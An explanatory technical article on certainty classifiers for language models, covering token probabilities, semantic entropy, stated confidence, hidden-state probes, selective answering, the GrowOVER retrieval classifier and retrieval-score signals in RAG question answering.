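# Certainty classifiers for language models: deciding which answers to trust, and testing whether the decision is informed

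## What is a certainty signal, and why would anyone need one?

A certainty classifier is a small statistical model that estimates whether a language model's answer is correct. It bases the estimate on certainty signals rather than looking the answer up. These signals are quantities taken from the language model, its input or its output, such as the probability the language model gave to its own words or how often it repeats an answer when asked again. Developers use the estimate to decide which answers to show users and which to hold back.

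The need for a certainty signal is clearest when a model answers from a document that contains an error. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Who directed the classic 30s western Stagecoach?" from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with supporting documents. The document for this question names John Ford. If someone replaced his name with that of Howard Hawks, another director of westerns, and changed nothing else, a model that read the page might well answer "Howard Hawks". That answer would be as short and well formed as the correct one, so a reader who didn't know the film couldn't tell it was wrong.

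Liu and colleagues made this kind of swap throughout their question set, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to put a plausible wrong answer into each document. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with no document and 88.8% with the original one. With the altered document it answered 35.8% correctly, about half its score with no document.

Systems that answer from documents in this way use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search component fetches passages that resemble the question from a database, and the software adds them to the model's prompt. The model can then use facts that are too recent or too obscure for its training data. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) notes that the technique is now widespread in industry. But the search ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question,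 and the altered Stagecoach page resembles it about as closely as the original does.

One might hope that a wrong answer would at least sound hesitant. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, checked this on 100 factual questions. GPT-4o got 74 of them right without documents, then lost 56.8% of those 74 when it received three false passages. It also lost 37.8% with Wikipedia passages chosen to support the right answer, so false content explains only part of the damage. The wording is more telling. Yigit-Sert graded the tone of the wrong answers by hand, from 0 for hedged to 2 for assertive, and the average was 1.6 points higher with false passages than with the Wikipedia ones. On a scale that short, the errors must have gone from mostly hedged to mostly assertive. (The prompt that produced the false passages asked for a confident tone,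 which the answers may have picked up.)

These models date from 2024, and the rates may be lower for current ones. But greater ability does not remove the problem, because a reader who had never heard of the film would make the same mistake given the same page.

### What there is to measure

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The director of Stagecoach was John", the token "Ford" might get a probability of 0.97. These next-token probabilities describe how the text is likely to continue given everything in the prompt, including any errors.

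A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every position in the text. A single number rarely means anything to a human reader, but together the numbers hold the information the model has extracted from the text so far, including some that never appears in the answer.

A classifier, such as a spam filter, is a function that sorts inputs into categories, with settings that a computer has fitted to labelled examples. Liu and colleagues built theirs by running a language model on thousands of questions, recording its internal numbers each time, and marking each answer right or wrong against a reference. They then fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the mark from the numbers. The forest's input does not include the reference answers, which are used only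 to produce the marks for training and testing.

### Four families of signal

The simplest signal is the probability of the answer itself. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that this product shrinks as answers grow longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.35, less than a single token at 0.5. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) therefore take the nth root for an answer of n tokens, so that the two answers score 0.9 and 0.5. A remaining difficulty is that the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Ford", "John Ford" and "It was John Ford".

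Agreement between repeated samples avoids that problem. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. In a simplified version that only counts answers, ten samples that all name Ford give an entropy of 0. Eight for Ford and one each for two other directors give 0.64, and ten different names give 2.30.

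A third option is to ask the model how certain it is. Liu and colleagues prompted each model for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty, and found the numbers systematically too high. Their usefulness varied by model. When Llama 3 8B gave its number after answering, the best cut-off correctly classified 78.9% of its trivia answers as right or wrong, compared with 69.9% for calling every answer right. For Llama 2 13B the figures were 59.9% and 59.1%, so the stated number barely helped.

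A model can also state its confidence in hedging words such as "probably", which a second model then grades. Tao and colleagues compared 80 models on difficult exam questions and found these grades more informative than stated numbers or token probabilities. Some of that success came from the smallest models, which often ignored the instructions. The grading model marked such replies as highly uncertain, and the score separated right from wrong in those cases because badly formatted replies also tended to be wrong.

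The fourth family uses probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. Liu and colleagues applied a probe to the hidden state at the first token of the answer, before the model had written the rest. At the best layer, the probe correctly classified 75.9% of Llama 3 8B's trivia answers and 67.9% of Llama 2 13B's. It did slightly worse than the stated number on one model and clearly better on the other, so I would not infer a general ranking from these figures.

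*GrowOVER* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used a probe of this kind on the last hidden state to label answers reliable, misleading or uncertain.

Practical constraints often determine which signal to use. Repeated sampling and stated confidence need only the model's text, so they work with a commercial model behind an interface, but sampling requires running the model several times for each answer. Token probabilities and hidden states are available from a single run if the provider exposes them. A probe also needs correctness labels before it can produce a score.

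### Certainty and correctness

Certainty is a property of a model given a prompt, while correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world. Two models can differ in how certain they are that John Ford directed Stagecoach, but the answer is right for both. In Santilli and colleagues' notation, the uncertainty score is a function of the prompt and the answer, while the correctness score also takes a reference answer. No amount of information about the model can replace that reference answer. A certainty signal is therefore useful only to the extent that it correlates with correctness, which has to be measured for each kind of question and document.

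If all ten samples repeat "Howard Hawks" from the altered page, semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related test that kept the question but replaced the passage containing the evidence. On CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, the paper's own method still answered 3.6 to 7.6% of these prompts, while a rule based on semantic entropy answered most of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, because no threshold on it could lower the share of answered prompts to the level set for the other methods, but a system that relied on it would still have let most of those answers through.

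### Selective answering

Selective answering means picking a threshold, trusting the answers that score above it and rejecting the rest. Coverage is the share of answers that are trusted, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Its six right answers score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.41, and its four wrong ones score 0.80, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.15.

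| Threshold | Trusted answers | Coverage | Error among trusted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.78 | 4 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 30% | 0% |

Raising the threshold usually lowers the error, but not always. Going from 0.60 to 0.78, for example, drops two right answers and keeps the wrong one at 0.80. If the score were uninformative, the error would stay at 40% on average at any threshold. Getting three answers out of three right also doesn't mean the error rate will be zero on the next hundred questions. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that how far one can rely on a threshold chosen from a limited sample is a separate statistical question.

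The best row depends on how bad a mistake is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a right answer 1 − t points, a wrong one −t, and a rejected one zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, trusting it scores p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t on average, which simplifies to p − t. Trusting an answer is therefore better than rejecting it exactly when p is greater than t. The six-answer row of the table does best when t is 0.5, and the three-answer row does best when t is 0.75, where a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains.

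Developers can also train a language model to decline questions by itself. That produces one level of coverage (the share of questions answered) and one error rate, whereas adjusting a threshold gives a range of coverage levels, each with its own error rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares the two approaches at equal coverage, because a model can look more accurate by answering fewer questions.

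### Early history

The reject option is older than language models. Chow studied it in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for machines that sort patterns into classes. His rule rejects a pattern when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold, and for any given error rate it rejects as few patterns as possible. The proof assumes the true probabilities are known, but a certainty classifier has only estimates of them, so the guarantee does not apply.

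El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the subject much of its present vocabulary. They described a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that decides whether to accept the prediction, and they studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. They wanted a system that could take an error limit, say 2%, and answer as many cases as possible within it. They also showed that a classifier can avoid errors altogether if the true rule is one of a finite list of candidates, by answering only where every candidate that fits the training data agrees. For infinite families of rules there is no such general guarantee, and in the worst case the classifier has to reject everything. Their analysis assumes that the labels are noise-free and that one of the candidate rules is correct, which can't be assumed for open-ended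 questions put to a language model.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, applied these ideas to large language models at Anthropic and tested two quantities. The first, P(True), scores a particular answer. After the model produces an answer, it is shown that answer again as a proposed one and asked to choose between true and false. The score is the probability it gives to "true". With their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. The results depended a good deal on the prompt. Without worked examples, the scores bunched around 50%. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers first helped more on short questions than on code or mathematics.

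P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate of the probability that it can answer a question, made before it produces any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the opposite label. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict these labels from the question. On new trivia questions, this classifier scored a question the model usually got right above one it usually got wrong 86.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same trivia-trained classifier reached 92.8% on arithmetic but only 60.6% on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages of text. Adding other tasks, including LAMBADA, to the training data raised the LAMBADA figure to 85.3%.

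Kadavath and colleagues noted that P(IK) might not reflect self-knowledge, because a classifier trained this way might learn only how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, they compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, but the effect was small.

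## How does one such classifier work, step by step?

The classifier in *GrowOVER* is small enough to describe completely. Ko and colleagues at Seoul National University presented it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024. It works with Llama 2 7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, and with Wikipedia as it stood from August to December of that year. Llama 2 is long out of date, but systems from 2026 still arrange their parts in much the same way.

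Ko and colleagues wanted a language model to keep up with changes to Wikipedia without monthly retraining. They trained Llama 2 further on about 12,000 articles from the 20 August 2023 snapshot, going through them four times, and then froze the model. After that, it could get Wikipedia's additions and corrections only from retrieved documents.

### Unchanged, Changed and New

GrowOVER is first of all a benchmark, a set of test questions with reference answers. GPT-4 wrote 32,807 questions from the August snapshot and marked the sentences containing each answer as evidence. Each month after that, software compared every article with its previous version. A sentence counted as unchanged if it nearly matched an old sentence or followed from one. It counted as changed if it resembled an old sentence but contradicted it, and GPT-4 confirmed the contradiction. It counted as new if it didn't resemble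 any sentence in the old version. Each question gets the same label (unchanged, changed or new) as its evidence.

| Kind | Example question | Answer | Number in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Which airport do most Manhattan travellers prefer for its closeness? | LaGuardia | 32,422 |
| Changed | Who is the prime minister of Cambodia? | Hun Manet (previously Hun Sen) | 290 |
| New | Who is directing the film of Taylor Swift's Eras Tour? | Sam Wrench | 4,936 |

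A second part of the benchmark consists of conversations between a user and an expert, mostly three or four turns long. Each turn in these conversations has its own kind.

These kinds describe edits to an article, and an edit may have little to do with events in the world. One New question is about the city where Benjamin Netanyahu was born, presumably because an editor had added or rewritten the sentence that names Tel Aviv. Ko and colleagues asked crowd workers to check 30 New sentences and 30 Changed ones. The workers' majority verdict matched the label for 26 of the New sentences and 29 of the Changed ones. But the workers compared each sentence with the old article, so their check couldn't show whether a fact was new to the language model.

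A question's kind can also change, because any question whose evidence goes a month without being edited or deleted becomes Unchanged. October's 36,863 Unchanged questions are exactly September's 37,648 questions minus 785 deletions. Up to 14% of them therefore rest on sentences that entered Wikipedia after the model's August training. This affects the later tests but not the classifier's training, which uses only September questions.

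### One question through the system

One of the Unchanged questions asks for the average salary of goalkeepers in Major League Soccer in 2013. The right answer is $85,296. Llama 2 answered $110,000 when it had no documents.

The search component turns the question into a list of numbers called an embedding, and does the same for every passage in a database of about 112,000 Wikipedia articles. It then fetches the three passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. For the salary question, the first passage gave both the goalkeepers' average and the average for all players, $148,693. The second described the league's pool of emergency goalkeepers, and the third was about Lionel Messi's earnings.

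Ko and colleagues' system writes three prompts, each with the question and one of the three passages, and runs the model to the end of each prompt. This yields three hidden states from the last layer, each a list of 4,096 numbers. When Ko and colleagues tried the common design of putting all three passages into one prompt, the model answered $148,693, the figure for all players.

The classifier is a single linear layer with 4,096 inputs and three outputs, one for each verdict. "Reliable" is meant for cases where the model has the right answer, "misleading" for those where it has an answer that may be wrong, and "uncertain" for those where it has none. For each verdict, the layer multiplies every number in the hidden state by its own weight and adds up the products. That takes 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, compared with seven billion in the language model. A function called softmax then raises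 e to the power of each sum and divides each result by their total, so the three probabilities add up to 1. Sums of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11.

The system chooses the passage with the highest probability of "reliable":

D* = the passage D, out of D₁, D₂ and D₃, for which p(reliable | h(Q, D)) is highest  (1)

Here Q is the question, h(Q, D) is the hidden state for the prompt that combines Q with passage D, and p is the classifier's probability. Suppose the salary passage gets 0.73 and the other two get 0.20 and 0.15. The system picks the salary passage, and only then the model writes an answer, using that passage's prompt alone. In Ko and colleagues' run, the answer was $85,296.

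If "reliable" is also the most probable of the three verdicts for the chosen prompt, the system trusts the answer and stops. Unlike a threshold, this rule can reject an answer that is more likely to be reliable than one it trusts. For example, the system trusts an answer with probabilities of 0.40 for reliable, 0.35 for misleading and 0.25 for uncertain, but rejects one with 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The rule has no cut-off to adjust, so a developer who wanted to trust fewer answers would have to replace it.

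### Searching again

When the verdict is "misleading" or "uncertain", the system searches again. By then it has a draft answer, and even a doubtful draft may contain useful search terms. A wrong draft can also send the search in the wrong direction, so the formula relies on the draft only as far as the classifier trusts it:

ω = λ × p(reliable | h(Q, D*))  (2)

score(D) = (1 − ω) × sim(E(Q), E(D)) + ω × sim(E(Q + y), E(D))  (3)

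E is the embedding of a text, sim is the similarity of two embeddings, and Q + y is the question with the draft answer y attached. The weight ω sets how much the draft counts, and λ is a constant that Ko and colleagues tuned on the classifier's training data. With their main search component, λ is 2. That value makes sense because a rejected prompt always has a reliable probability below one half (at one half or more, no other verdict could be more probable), so doubling that probability spreads ω over the range from 0 to 1.

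Suppose the reliable probability is 0.3, so that ω is 0.6. Passage A has a similarity of 0.70 to the question and 0.50 to the question with the draft, so its score is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.58. Passage B, with similarities of 0.60 and 0.65, scores higher, at 0.63. If the reliable probability were only 0.05, ω would be 0.1, and A would score higher, at 0.68 to B's 0.61.

The system skips the passages it has already fetched, takes the three best new ones and repeats the selection. It then returns whichever of the two answers the classifier rates as more likely to be reliable. This procedure raised the average answer score by a little over one point. Rejecting the first answer only triggers a second search, and the user still gets an answer even if both rounds end in "uncertain".

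Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) use a similar loop in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*. Their system also fetches three passages at a time and adds the draft answer to the query. However, it first tries to answer the question without documents, and it accepts a draft when the estimated probability of correctness reaches 0.6. After at most four rounds of searching, it returns the draft with the highest estimate.

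### Where the training labels come from

Ko and colleagues labeled each training example using two facts about it, the kind of question and whether the passage contained the evidence. They did not use the more obvious method of grading the language model's own answers.

| | Passage contains the evidence | Passage does not |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | reliable | no label |
| Changed | no label | misleading |
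| New | no label | uncertain |

The rule rests on an assumption about what information the model has. If Llama 2's training data included a fact that still holds, and the search finds the right passage, the model should be able to answer correctly. If the fact has changed since training and the search fails, it should give the old answer, such as Hun Sen for the prime minister of Cambodia. If the training data never included the fact and the search fails, it should have no basis for an answer. Nobody grades the answers at any point in this procedure.

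The training set for questions had 512 Unchanged, 245 Changed and 512 New examples. A separate classifier for dialogue had 512, 133 and 512. Changed examples were scarce, and the 245 used for questions were most of the 290 available from September. Those 245 are 19% of the training set but less than 1% of all September questions. The classifier's probabilities reflect the training mix, so a 0.7 probability that an answer is reliable need not mean that the model would be right 70% of the time in use.

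The three empty cells are a bigger problem. For example, almost any language model could answer the question about the Eras Tour film if it were given a passage that names Sam Wrench. But training never pairs a New question with the right passage, so the classifier has to extrapolate from examples that differ in either the question or the passage.

The gaps also leave it unclear what the classifier learns. Every "reliable" example pairs an old fact with the right passage, and every other example has neither. A classifier could therefore separate "reliable" from the rest perfectly by checking only whether the passage answers the question, or only whether the question concerns an old fact. Neither check requires information about how certain the language model is. The passage check might be enough for choosing among three passages, since the question is the same in all three prompts, but it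 is a weaker basis for deciding whether to trust the model's answer.

The hidden state carries some information about the passage. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, examined it at the last token of the prompt in three newer models. They gave the models documents that were relevant, distracting (similar to the question but no help in answering it) or random. Prompts with random documents formed a separate group by the middle layers. Prompts with relevant documents overlapped with those with distracting ones until much later, and the two groups were still partly mixed in the last layer, which Ko and colleagues' classifier uses. A search returns passages that resemble the question, so when it fails, it should mostly return distracting ones. However, much of this evidence comes from plots that reduce each hidden state to two dimensions, and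 a classifier that uses all 4,096 numbers may separate groups that overlap in the plots.

### Does a model know what it was trained on?

Some of Ko and colleagues' own results test the assumption behind the labels. They ran the August-trained model on September's questions without any documents, and scored the word overlap between its answers and the reference answers from 0 to 100. The average score was 18.0 on Unchanged questions, 13.4 on New ones and 6.1 on Changed ones. This order fits the assumption. But if training on a fact were enough to know it, the Unchanged score should have been far higher than 18, and well above the score for facts that the model had supposedly never seen.

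The labels fit some individual cases and not others. Without documents, the model gave the rank of Kyrylo Budanov, the Ukrainian intelligence chief, as major general, while the updated article had lieutenant general. The "misleading" label is meant to catch outdated answers like this. In a dialogue about the Marshall Islands, one turn labelled New asks how the early settlers navigated between the islands. The model reproduced the evidence sentence almost word for word without a document, so that sentence, or one very like it, must have been in its training data.

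O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 20 invented facts one after another, then asked it about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when its training repeated a plain statement of each fact, and 46% when it used 24 varied examples per fact. Training on one fact at a time makes forgetting especially likely, so the 1% figure should not be applied to Llama 2, which trained on thousands of articles together. But the experiment does show that a model can train on a fact and still be unable to use it.

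O'Neill and colleagues also found that a model retains some effect of training on facts it can no longer recall. When the model failed every question about a fact trained by repetition, the probability it gave to the original statement had typically kept 69% of its increase from training, measured on a logarithmic scale. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model's internal states indicate whether a query appeared in its training data. The researchers also used those states to predict whether the model would make something up, with an average accuracy of 84%. Familiarity and the ability to answer may often go together, but labels based on what the model trained on reward a classifier for detecting familiarity, even when the model can't answer.

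The label rule requires few resources, works automatically on each month's snapshot, and produced a classifier whose trusted answers were better on average than those it rejected. The labels must therefore carry some information about correctness, though the link is indirect.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking*, trained a similar classifier on a language model's answers to 2,000 questions, 1,000 marked correct and 1,000 marked wrong. The classifier read the hidden state from a middle layer just before the first word of the answer. To judge a passage, they computed the classifier's confidence with the passage in the prompt and subtracted its confidence for the question alone. A positive difference means that the passage helped. By their description, though, the training prompts contained only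 questions, so the marked answers alone do not show whether the score means the same thing when the prompt includes a passage.

A researcher could do the same for GrowOVER, because Ko and colleagues published each question with its answer, evidence and kind. The researcher would have a model answer the questions, mark the results and fill in all six cells of the table.

### A verdict before the answer

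Ko and colleagues' classifier reads the question and the passage and gives its verdict before an answer exists, so the verdict is a forecast. So is P(IK), the estimate of whether a model can answer a question, which Kadavath and colleagues also read off at the final token of the text. Such a forecast can't distinguish between different answers to the same prompt. If the model picks its words with some randomness, it can answer "John Ford" on one run and "Howard Hawks" on the next, and both answers get the same score.

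Such forecasts can still be informative. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will be correct. The paper tests this on 444 tasks. Prompt length alone predicts success better than chance, so a probe could do well just by picking up length. To control for this, the researchers removed the part of each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers that a linear function of prompt length could explain. Ko and colleagues report no comparable control for passage length or other surface features that might differ between old and new facts.

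Liu, Tang and Tung read the model's internal numbers after it has written the answer. To find out which part of the text matters, they blanked out one part at a time and retrained their detector. They measured the effect in AUROC, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. When the prompt contained passages, blanking the answer lowered AUROC by about 0.02, from 0.93. Blanking the question or the passages lowered it by at most 0.006. The answer is thus the most useful part to read, but the small loss suggests that much of the signal is available without it. A detector that ran before the model answered might lose more, because some of the remaining measurements record how strongly the answer's tokens drew on the earlier text, and those don't exist until the model has answered.

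## Which features of the question, the documents and the answer carry information?

Ko and colleagues' classifier takes as input a single hidden state, in which the language model has combined the question with the passage. Other researchers measure the question, the documents and the answer separately, so they can see which measurements help.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a random forest to predict whether BERT's answers were correct. It used seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest probabilities that BERT gave to candidate answers. BERT answered by selecting text from a passage supplied with the question, so there was no search step. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another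 set, such as trivia or questions about news articles.

Kamath and colleagues measured coverage, the share of questions the system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right. With the top probability as the only signal, coverage was 48.2%. The random forest raised it to 53.7% when trained only on examples from SQuAD, and to 56.1% when half of its training examples came from a third question set that was not in the test. Even a perfect selector would have reached only 74.9%, because BERT got about 60% of the questions right.

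Passage length may have helped the random forest even though it doesn't measure how certain the model is. News articles and web snippets differ in length from SQuAD's paragraphs, so length could help identify which dataset a question came from. The forest could then correct for BERT's probabilities being too high on the unfamiliar datasets.

### The question

The type, subject and length of a question are informative because a model answers some kinds of question correctly more often than others. These features are available before the search starts and take almost no computation to measure. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) gave Google's open model Gemma 2 9B five retrieved passages per question. It correctly answered 80% of TriviaQA, 65% of Natural Questions (real questions typed into Google), 52% of PopQA, which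 asks about subjects of varying popularity, and 40% of RefuNQ, where some questions concern things that don't exist.

If a test mixed TriviaQA and RefuNQ equally, a classifier that knew only which set each question came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 on these figures, and exactly 0.5 within either set. A classifier may therefore score high on a mixed test without using any information from the language model.

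A developer can also prompt the model to state its confidence before it answers. When Liu and colleagues tested this with six models, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.74 on trivia and 0.49 to 0.54 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to make the same forecast, which they called P(IK), and it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia. Their model was different and much larger, but the contrast suggests that a model can contain more information about whether it will answer correctly than its stated confidence conveys.

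### The documents

A search component scores every passage it considers, so retrieval scores are available without extra computation before the model writes anything. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) tested how well these scores predict answer quality. A compressed version of Llama 3 8B answered Natural Questions in at most five words, using the top two passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Tian and colleagues scored each answer by F1, its word overlap with the reference answer.

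They compared three search methods. BM25 counts the words that the question and the passage share, and gives rare words more weight. MonoT5 reorders BM25's best 100 passages with a model that reads the question and the passage together. E5 compares embeddings of the question and the passage. The average F1 was 0.33 with BM25, 0.40 with MonoT5 and 0.48 with E5.

They computed five signals from the search results for each of 3,610 test questions, then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each signal ordered the answers by quality. The correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if one tends to reverse the other.

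| Signal from the search results | BM25 | MonoT5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the retrieval scores | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| Score of the top passage | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| How tightly the embeddings of question and passages cluster | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Whether top passages resemble each other more than low-ranked ones | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| A trained model's estimate of search quality | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

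A different signal ranks first for E5 than for the other two methods, and two of the signals change sign. A developer would therefore need to refit a classifier built on retrieval scores whenever they replaced the search component.

Kamthan (2026) also had trouble using the spread of the scores in *AB-RAG*, a system that keeps fetching passages until its estimated confidence is high enough. Kamthan first subtracted the spread from the confidence, reasoning that scattered scores meant an unsure search. On 200 questions answered by Claude Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the subtracted spread alone had an AUROC of 0.427. Reversing the sign gave 0.573. Kamthan then took scattered scores to mean that the search had separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

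Both explanations are plausible, and the data give little basis for choosing between them. With 200 questions, an AUROC near 0.57 has an uncertainty of almost ±0.09, so it could be due to chance. On the same question set, the reversed signal scored 0.429 for a small Qwen model, which would support the original theory.

Retrieval scores may be even less useful when relevance is hard to see from the wording. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) tested 14 search methods on BRIGHT, a benchmark for retrieval that requires reasoning. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from the top five documents, and GPT-4o graded the answers. With BM25, the top document's score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.573. For three methods the AUROC was below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to have slightly higher scores than right ones. A measure based on the gap between scores did at least as well for every method,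 but for BM25 it reached only 0.586, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Whether a passage helps the model

Resemblance to the question is only a proxy for whether a passage leads the model to a right answer. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a small model to predict this directly. For each training question, they retrieved five passages and had the language model answer from each one separately. A passage's utility is the average of two scores. The first is 1 if a larger model judges the answer right and 0 if it judges it wrong. The second, from 0 to 1, measures how well the passage supports the answer. A right answer with support of 0.9 gives a utility of 0.95, and a wrong one with the same support gives 0.45.

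For the question "Who sings does he love me with Reba?", Gemma 2 9B correctly answered Linda Davis when given a passage about the song. It named other singers when given two passages about an album of Reba McEntire's duets. The first passage therefore has high utility and the other two have low utility, although all three are about Reba's duets.

The utility model is built on BERT and reads the question with one passage at a time. Training penalises the model when it fails to score the more useful of two passages higher by a set margin, and when it misjudges whether the answer was right. In use, it scores each of the five passages, and the highest score becomes the certainty signal for an answer based on all five, on the assumption that one good passage is enough.

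Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata compared this signal with three others on 400 test questions from each of six sets. These are the AUROC figures for Gemma 2 9B:

| Question set | Perplexity (from token probabilities) | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Passage utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| WebQuestions | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
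| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| PopQA | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| RefuNQ | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Passage utility scored highest on five of the six sets, although it had no access to the answer or the language model's internal state. It led less consistently with other models. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it scored 0.78 on TriviaQA, while P(True) scored 0.88.

The utility model was trained on marked answers, covering tens of thousands of questions for the larger datasets, whereas perplexity and semantic entropy need no training. When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained the utility model on SQuAD alone and applied it to other datasets, its AUROC stayed at 0.82 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.57 on WebQuestions. Some of its advantage must therefore have come from familiarity with the kind of question, so the comparison doesn't show that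 documents carry more information than answers.

The training target also mattered. When the researchers ranked passages only by how well they supported the answer, the average AUROC for Gemma 2 9B on development questions fell from 0.79 to 0.71, lower than the 0.77 they got with no ranking. Support alone is a poor target because a misleading passage can fully support the wrong answer it caused, as the altered Stagecoach page supports "Howard Hawks".

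In one failure, the question was which magazine with a yellow border first appeared in September 1888. The right answer is *National Geographic*, but the search returned a passage about *The Yellow Book*, a British quarterly of the 1890s, and the model gave that title. The utility score was high, and the model repeated the same title when sampled again, so checking for agreement between samples would not have caught the error either.

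### The answer

Once the model has answered, its token probabilities are available. Perplexity summarises them in one number. To compute it, take the logarithm of each token's probability, average the results, reverse the sign and raise e to that power:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ))  (4)

For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the perplexity is 1.41. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the length-adjusted probability that Tao and colleagues used. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, about as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

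Tian and colleagues combined perplexity with the search signals by linear regression, which gives each signal a weight and adds up the results. They fitted the weights on 8,757 other questions. The rank correlations with answer quality were as follows:

| Signals | BM25 | MonoT5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five search signals | 0.245 | 0.286 | 0.295 |
| Answer perplexity | 0.304 | 0.258 | 0.287 |
| Both | 0.351 | 0.362 | 0.392 |
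| Both, with perplexity of the passages | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.399 |
| All of these, with readability and text quality | 0.373 | 0.386 | 0.397 |

With E5, the two kinds of signal are about equally informative alone and clearly more informative together, so each must contain information that the other lacks. Even together, they account for only about 15% of the variation in the ranking of the answers (a correlation of 0.392). If half of the answers were perfect and the rest worthless, this correlation would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73, and a correlation of 0.295 would correspond to 0.67. A system that relied on the combined score would still rank many wrong answers above right ones.

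Passage perplexity applies the same formula to the retrieved text and measures how poorly the model predicts that text, given the question. In an example from Tian and colleagues, Llama 3 correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the player with the most NBA MVP awards when it had no documents, but failed when given a relevant passage that described his record without naming him. The model could not easily connect the passage to the question, so the passage had higher perplexity.

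Adding passage perplexity to the search signals raised the correlation from 0.245 to 0.282 with BM25, the weakest search method, but only from 0.295 to 0.309 with E5. Readability formulas, which were designed for human readers and count things like sentence length and unfamiliar words, added at most another 0.013.

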